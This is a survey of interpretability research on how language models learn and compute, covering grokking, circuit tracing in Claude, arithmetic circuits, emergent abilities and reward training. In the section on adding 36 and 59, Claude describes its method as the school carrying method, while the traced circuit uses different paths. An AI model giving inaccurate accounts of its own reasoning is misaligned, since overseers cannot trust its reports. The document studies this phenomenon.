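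Other networks may solve the same task differently, so knowing that a network has generalised is not enough to identify its method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier research that found two algorithms for modular addition, a "Clock" that works much like the one above and a "Pizza" that also arranges the numbers in circles.

### What changes before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they used two metrics to measure how much of it was already present at earlier checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the loss after keeping only the parts of the output that belong to the five circles, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after removing those parts, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memorised answers.

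| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on other pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network had largely built the general solution before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. During circuit formation, leftovers from memorisation still interfered with its answers to those pairs, and accuracy jumped when training removed the leftovers.

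Training favored removing them because it included weight decay, which constantly pulls every parameter towards zero. A solution that gives the same answers with smaller parameters therefore has an advantage. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, these networks never grokked.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that grokking results from competition between two circuits. A memorising circuit needs larger parameters for each additional example, while a general circuit needs parameters of about the same size however many examples there are. The network should therefore memorise when the training set is small enough. The theory predicts that a network that has grokked will go back to memorising if it is then trained on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

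Nanda and colleagues could define the two measures only after they understood the finished circuit, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would occur.

### A shorter description

Another way to describe the change is that the network finds a shorter description of its data. The minimum description length principle says that the best model $M$ of some data $D$ is the one that minimizes

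$$H(D\mid M) + C(M).$$

$C(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and $H(D\mid M)$ is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model. A table of the training answers reduces $H(D\mid M)$ to zero, but the table is as long as the answers. For about 3,830 sums with 113 possible answers each, that is roughly 26,000 bits. The expression (a+b)%113, which gives every answer in many programming languages, takes nine characters, or 72 bits in a standard encoding.

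Nobody can calculate the shortest possible description of a network, but compressing the network gives an upper limit on that description's length. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues removed detail from the parameters for as long as the loss stayed within a set tolerance, then compressed the result. The compressed size rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) uses a different measure of complexity, which also fell between memorisation and generalisation.

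Beckmann and Queloz think this fall in complexity is hard to explain if models are just collections of surface statistics. Grokking refutes the claim that gradient descent can only store training examples or frequencies from them. But DeMoss and colleagues also trained networks without any penalty on complexity, and those stayed complex and never generalised. To learn the rule, the networks needed some pressure towards simpler solutions as well as accurate predictions on the training data.

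### From toy networks to language models

Grokking networks are trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, while language models are trained on a huge, varied body of text with comparatively little repetition. These differences could matter for grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

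The survey describes a similar sequence in language models, with an internal structure forming before the ability that depends on it. In one experiment, attention heads that follow grammatical relations appeared during a sharp drop in loss, before the model improved on a grammar test. Suppressing those heads delayed the improvement. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in the model's factual knowledge, which then improved rapidly.

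*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". It covers one Pythia model with a billion parameters and ten training runs of a model with 410 million. At step 512, the models still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the ten runs had a median accuracy of 97%.

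The circuit kept changing long after that. In the larger model, two attention heads in one layer carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer had become the most important. In every run, the three most important heads at the end differed from those at step 2,000. The number of neurons needed for the task generally fell, although it rose again in two runs after spikes in the loss.

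By the end, Yao and colleagues could capture most of the larger model's behaviour with one attention head and 18 neurons. They replaced this circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. This shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are" 83% as far as changing the subject itself did. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia.

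This only partly resembles the cleanup phase of grokking. Yao and colleagues didn't show that the early circuit had memorised anything, and the models' accuracy was slightly lower at the end than at step 2,000. They also chose parts of the final circuit by hand and have no tested explanation for why circuits shrink.

### Tracking features across checkpoints

Following a feature through training is difficult because two sparse autoencoders can find partly different features even in the same model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoids having to match features between autoencoders by using a crosscoder, which fits one list of features to all the checkpoints at once. Each feature keeps its place in the list, while its direction and strength can change from one checkpoint to the next.

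*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies a crosscoder to Pythia's activations. Features early in training tended to respond to particular tokens, while later ones responded to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had stopped improving.

Mechanisms that form separately can also combine. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke and Heindrich, 2023) traced a neuron that is active on German text, and neurons in later layers that complete common German sequences only when the German neuron is active. The two parts formed independently early in training, then gradually connected into one circuit. Many other neurons learned to detect a context early in training but later lost that ability.

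### Abilities that appear and then fade

Whole abilities can disappear too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports experiments on artificial sequences in which transformers could find an answer either from examples in their input or from associations stored in their parameters. They first learned to use the examples. With more training, they switched to the stored associations and lost the ability to use the examples, even though the training loss was still falling. The strength of the penalty on large parameters affected how long the ability lasted.

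Whether in-context learning developed at all also depended on the training data. It developed when items came in bursts and many kinds of item were rare, because a recent example is then especially useful. When the same items were spread evenly, the networks memorized the answers instead. Ordinary text has both properties, since a name that is rare overall can appear many times on one page.

Some researchers look for stages of development without deciding in advance which ability to track. They measure how freely the parameters can change without increasing the loss. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, then for small $\varepsilon$ it is roughly proportional to

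$$\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is called the local learning coefficient. Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$. If the extra loss is $x^2 + y^2$, the allowed settings form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the extra loss is only $x^2$, then $y$ makes no difference and the allowed settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. A smaller coefficient therefore means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer details of the parameters matter.

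Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found that estimates of this coefficient change direction around recognisable events in a transformer's development, such as the formation of induction heads. So far, researchers have matched these changes to events only after training, and nobody has used the coefficient to predict a new stage. Development doesn't always happen in stages. In Farrugia-Roberts's small transformers, for example, the belief geometry sharpened smoothly for most of training.

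### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers also debate sudden improvements in what models can do. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that performance on a task that requires such an ability stays at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it.

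Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token has an independent 50% chance of being right, the whole answer is right 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token the figure is 3%, and at 90% it is 35%. Steady improvement on each token therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

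This explains some of the reported jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pretraining loss rather than their size. On multiple-choice exam questions, performance began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain value. The same threshold appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer, which can change smoothly.

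The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that changing the metric did not remove the jumps in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks either. It also questions Schaeffer and colleagues' test for emergence, which requires the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median gap between successive models. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the ratio would be only 8.5, despite the obvious jump at the end.

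Researchers have since also found abrupt changes within single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed sharply at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some emergent abilities but not others, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's mechanisms.

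The shape of a performance curve is poor evidence of whether a mechanism has formed. In grokking, accuracy jumps suddenly even though the circuit behind it grew gradually. Sudden changes can also produce a smooth curve. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. Because the drops came at different times for different tokens, the average loss fell smoothly.

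A jump in accuracy can also come from a change in the training data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracks OLMo-2-1B, an open language model trained on about 4 trillion tokens before its developers switched to a smaller, curated set of texts for the last part of pretraining. During that last part, its accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition problems and from 38% to 98% on a task that involved copying colours, probably because the new texts contained more material like the test questions.

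## What do large language models compute between input and output?

To explain how a large language model reaches an answer, researchers have to find out which concepts it uses and then how it combines them.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the Golden Gate Bridge feature by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, but roughly 65% were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token.

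If the feature represents the bridge, it should be active whenever the text is about the bridge (sensitivity) and only then (specificity). To check specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for text clearly about the bridge. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included activations on references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

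*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is misleading, because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The strongest activations have the most influence on the output, which weakens the objection, but the name still fits only those activations.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the bridge. The researchers made only a basic check, using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. In every case, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features. The feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, which is more surprising because the autoencoder was trained only on text.

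Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with this feature turned up. Beckmann and Queloz describe how the model steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but the experiment is weaker evidence of what it does at normal levels. The model claimed to be the bridge when the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, which no ordinary text would produce.

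*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature in Claude that responded to errors in computer code. It was active when a variable called "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling occurred in an English sentence. It was also active for other errors, such as division by zero. When the researchers raised the feature's activation on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the result the code would have given without the mistake.

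The other feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on the name "bar" when that function passed its inputs to a second function that added them, but not when the second function multiplied them. The name is the same in both cases, so a fixed association with the word "bar" can't explain the difference. The model has to use the definitions given earlier in the text.

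### Tracing a circuit

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for this. They start with the feed-forward units, whose individual neurons are hard to interpret, and train a more readable substitute. Each feature in the substitute reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, the substitute's version of the feed-forward output at layer $\ell$ is

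$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k},$$

where each $W^{k\to\ell}$ is a table of learned weights. Training rewards the substitute for matching the original outputs and for using only a few features at a time.

The match is never exact, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. Every feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

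$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}.$$

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature's input.

These contributions form an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the unimportant ones. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the points and explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then group by hand the features that have similar meanings.

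The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute could produce the same output through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test it by intervening on the original model. Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a substitute model with 30 million features. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the cases below as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

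### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contains the second route, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital features both promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

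Lindsey and colleagues tested each step. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The best evidence for the middle step comes from swapping the state. The researchers recorded the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, then ran the Dallas prompt with those features in place of the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the Dallas prompt refers to California, so the later part of the circuit must take the state from the features that the researchers changed. Swaps to places that aren't US states sometimes worked too, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

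*ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers have found a very similar circuit in a model other than Claude, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also introduces a program that automatically groups and describes the parts of a graph, which matters because people who do this by hand may see the steps they expect.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) extends the graphs from single tokens to whole turns of a conversation. In one test, a model received 12 paragraphs of instructions and then one of eight questions, each meant to call on a particular paragraph. Each question increased the relevant paragraph's share of the influence on the answer, compared with a neutral question. A graph at this scale can show which instruction mattered, but it gives less detail about how the model applied it.

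### The same circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found similar circuits. Features for smallness and for opposites, most of them shared between languages, led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked which language to answer in. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were important enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

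The researchers could change each part separately:

| What they replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| The "opposite" features, with "synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| The "small" features, with "hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The features that detect the language | The same answer in the new language |

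The first replacement needed six times the synonym features' normal activation, so the parts are not perfectly interchangeable. They still work together across languages that share almost no words, which a model that only continued familiar strings could not do.

Lindsey and colleagues measured how common such sharing is by comparing the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. English still has a special role, because the shared features tend to have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

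### Choosing the rhyme first

Although Claude produces one token at a time, it sometimes chooses the rhyme for a line of verse before it starts writing the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line.

These features affected the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They could also make it end in "green", but only by intervening at the line break. In 25 other poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at this point produced a line ending in that word 70% of the time.

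The chosen word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison, and suppressing them made the model replace "like" with a word that suited "habit". As explained earlier, next-token training can encourage this kind of preparation.

This is planning in a limited sense. The model chooses a word to end the line and writes towards it, but the plan covers only that line. The experiments don't show that the model works out how each possible line would turn out before choosing. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the substitute model misses some of the features.

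### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give the correct answer, 95, because it is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

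The exact path uses something like a memorised addition table for single digits, as many people do. The approximate path differs from the method taught in schools, and there is no sign of carrying from one column to the next.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced the answer again within this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them through a separate process. Claude's explanation is therefore not reliable evidence of how it did the sum.

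The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic questions. One text that activated it was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore uses the same mechanism for both sums and citations.

### Numbers on a helix

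Other researchers have studied how models represent the numbers themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 81%, 77% and 98% right. In each, the activations for a number $a$ closely followed a combination of

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{360°\,a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{360°\,a}{T},\qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

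The first term places the numbers along a line, and each value of $T$ winds them around a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix. They propose that the models add by rotation, as the small network that learned modular addition did. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
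|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

In theory, the largest circle is enough to find the last two digits, but the other circles help to tell neighbouring numbers apart, as the extra circles do in modular addition. The line distinguishes numbers that share their last two digits, such as 95 and 195.

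To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix values for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the right number's full activations. A generic summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial curve by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

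Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced where in GPT-J the addition happens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the final position. The feed-forward units in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer. However, they could not determine how layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers, which is the essential step. In multiplication and division problems, the helix also described the numbers less well than the generic summary did.

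### Thousands of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 200 feed-forward neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for most correct answers. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. On 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other rules concern the last digit, or whether an input is even. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many of these neurons raise it.

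In Llama 3 8B, a program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, which was more than it fell on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

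Slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the right answer less support. The researchers had expected fewer rules to apply to the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues analysed Pythia's checkpoints from step 23,000 onward and found that the rules developed gradually, without the sudden improvement seen in grokking. They found no sign that the model had used a different method first. They concluded that language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

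### Do the two accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons differently. Consider a neuron whose input is proportional to

$$\cos\bigl(36°\,(a+b-5)\bigr).$$

A neuron might respond most strongly when $a+b$ ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule for sums ending in 5, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as using the circle that repeats every 10, and both descriptions would be right. In GPT-J, the inputs of the important neurons followed waves with the same periods as the helix, and formulas based on these waves preserved about 75% of the neurons' contribution to accuracy. A rule for a range of sums, such as 150 to 180, can likewise use the line and the largest circle.

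The accounts conflict over how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages, in which the model builds a representation of the sum and then reads it. In GPT-J, neurons before layer 19 mostly depend on the two inputs and later ones on their sum, which is good evidence for the second account. But nobody has isolated the step in between, so it could itself consist of many small rules, like Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods, and it explained less in Llama than in the other two models.

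A collection of rules doesn't have to be shallow. There are only 100 pairs of final digits, so 100 rules would give the last digit of every sum, and a rough estimate of the sum would give the remaining digits. Whether such a system has learned addition depends on how completely its rules cover the problems. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so its coverage is incomplete. Both studies used numbers that fit in a single token, and models that read one digit at a time must need additional steps to combine the digits.

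### Counting characters

Finding the end of a line is part of ordinary next-token prediction, unlike addition, which is a task that people set for language models. Some documents break their lines at a fixed width. A person can see the margin, but a model receives only tokens and has to work out where the next break belongs. If the earlier lines were 80 characters wide and the current one has reached 74, there is room for "metal" but not for "aluminium".

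*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the counting curve mentioned earlier. The model computes its position on the curve by adding up the lengths of the tokens in the current line. Different features are active on different stretches of the curve, much as a rat's place cells fire at different locations.

To find the space left, attention heads compare the current position with the width of the line. A simplified version with a circle shows how this could work. If the count $c$ and the line width $w$ are both angles on a circle, and a head first turns one of them by an amount equal to $d$ characters, their match is proportional to

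$$\cos\bigl(\theta\,(w-c-d)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle for one character. The match is best when exactly $d$ characters are left. Several heads with different values of $d$ can therefore measure the remaining space. The model then places its estimates of the remaining space and of the next word's length at right angles to each other, so that a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

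Gurnee and colleagues supported this account with interventions. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count. These errors are useful evidence because the way a mechanism counts should affect how it fails.

Later work suggests that models may not depend on the curve as much as this implies. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined a similar counting curve in another model. Removing the curve from one layer had little effect at ordinary line widths but caused larger errors as lines became wider. The model presumably had another way to find the end of a line of familiar length. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several open models and found that size alone did not determine how well they predicted line breaks.

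### What would have happened otherwise

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, distinguishes three kinds of question: what tends to occur together, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Answers to the first kind generally don't determine answers to the other two, so Pearl concluded that networks trained to predict passively observed data can master only the first.

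Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that text is not just a record of what occurs together. People also write about what they did, what followed and what might have been. To test whether a network can learn from such descriptions, they invented a simple language about systems of four variables, each calculated from the ones before it:

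$$V_j = U_j + w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}V_i.$$

$U_j$ is random noise, and each of the ten weights $w$ is −1, 0 or 1, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible systems.

Suppose $V_2 = V_1 + U_2$, where $U_2$ is noise that averages zero, and someone observes $V_1 = 1.0$ and $V_2 = 1.2$. The noise must have been 0.2, so if $V_1$ had been 3.0, $V_2$ would have been 3.2. Someone who knew only the average result of setting $V_1$ to 3.0 would have answered 3.0. Answering the counterfactual question requires working out the noise from what actually happened and keeping it the same in the imagined case.

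Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in two kinds of text. One kind listed noisy measurements from a system, sometimes after an intervention. The other gave counterfactual questions about a system with their correct answers. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text included only measurements. The transformer's average error on counterfactual questions about these systems was 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always guessing the average answer. It did no better on the systems that had counterfactual questions in the training text. It must therefore have learned how the 1,000 systems worked from their measurements, then answered the questions using a method it had learned from the other systems.

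The training text made this easier than ordinary language would, because it marked every intervention explicitly, always presented the variables in the same causal order, and included worked answers for more than 58,000 systems. But Butkus and Kriegeskorte needed only one success to refute the claim that training on prediction can never produce causal reasoning.

Linear probes could also predict the weights from the network's activations at the end of a system's name, even though the name was an arbitrary code. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the weight, compared with 33% for guessing. The probes were trained and tested only on systems for which the network had seen both kinds of text, so they don't show how it represented the other 1,000.

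In a final experiment, the researchers adjusted the activations in layer 3 until a probe read one weight as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers changed to those the altered system would give, which suggests that it was using the weight to calculate them. But the probe identified this weight correctly only 40% of the time at that layer, so it isn't clear exactly what the adjustment changed.

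## How much of current ability comes from next-token prediction?

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained their network on prediction alone, so they could credit its causal reasoning to prediction. Nobody can do that for the most capable systems of late 2026. Developers pretrain these systems on next-token prediction and then train them further with rewards, and the systems write out long reasoning and run computer programs before they answer. A given ability could come from any of these.

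### Problems with no answer to copy

AI agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them use tools, have solved important open problems in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The "dying percolation conjecture" is about whether a random network has an infinite connected cluster at the exact density where one is about to appear. Both solutions come with proofs that a computer can check, and no system could have retrieved them because nobody had written them before.

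Chandra and colleagues tested agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right with web search and 46 without it.

One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from black-hole theory, in four-dimensional space-time. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five dimensions, so a solver has to adapt its equations and solve them numerically. Two weaker agents with web access used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. Astra avoided this mistake, which is the one to expect from a solver that relies on retrieval.

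The experts' errors provide better evidence. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so the researchers couldn't rule out that answers had leaked. But an agent working from leaked answers would have repeated the experts' mistakes.

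The agents still relied heavily on what the models had memorised. Many of the problems need formulas from the literature that the prompts didn't supply, yet the agents did nearly as well without the web. The models must therefore have memorised much of that literature, but they couldn't have memorised how to adapt it to these cases.

These results are evidence against a table of stored answers like Blockhead's, but they don't establish how the agents reach new answers. A large collection of heuristics might also reach them if the system tries many combinations and checks the results. The agents also write and run scripts, so ordinary software does part of the calculation. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to new cases. They say that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own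 and, in their experience, are poor at choosing interesting questions.

### Training with rewards

In the most common form of reward training for reasoning, a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. A widely used method scores attempt $i$ by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

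where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail. Every reward then equals the mean, so every score is zero (in practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Reward training therefore depends on a model that already succeeds some of the time, and at the start that success has to come from earlier training.

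A model trained this way still returns a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities no longer estimate how internet text would continue. The online essay *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a dirty joke. ChatGPT might be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word, but it will often produce a different punchline because its later training discouraged swearing. "Next-token predictor" still accurately describes the model's output format, but it no longer fully describes what training selected for.

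### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reward training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

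$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reward training, the base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but reduces the second to zero. The average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test.

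Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The base models caught up with the trained ones when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k = 128$. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

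A model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the written solutions to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They concluded that reward training makes good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning.

Distillation, which uses next-token prediction to train a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did raise scores at every $k$. However, the stronger model in this test was DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with rewards, so the result doesn't show that prediction could have produced the ability without them.

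The finding is also less deflationary for long problems than it first appears, because making existing behaviour more reliable can create an ability that didn't exist in any practical sense. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete it about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it on 37% of attempts. The first model could produce each step, but nobody would ever see it produce the whole proof.

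### What the starting model has to contain

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model's pretraining text contains, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. On problems in this range, reward training improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yang Yue and colleagues would expect.

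The result was different when the reward training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. Pass@128 then rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

Pretraining still had to provide the basics. The same arithmetic can appear in different types of story, such as ones about a zoo or a school. Reward training failed to carry the skill over to a type of story that made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. It succeeded when that share was 1%, even with only the simplest problems.

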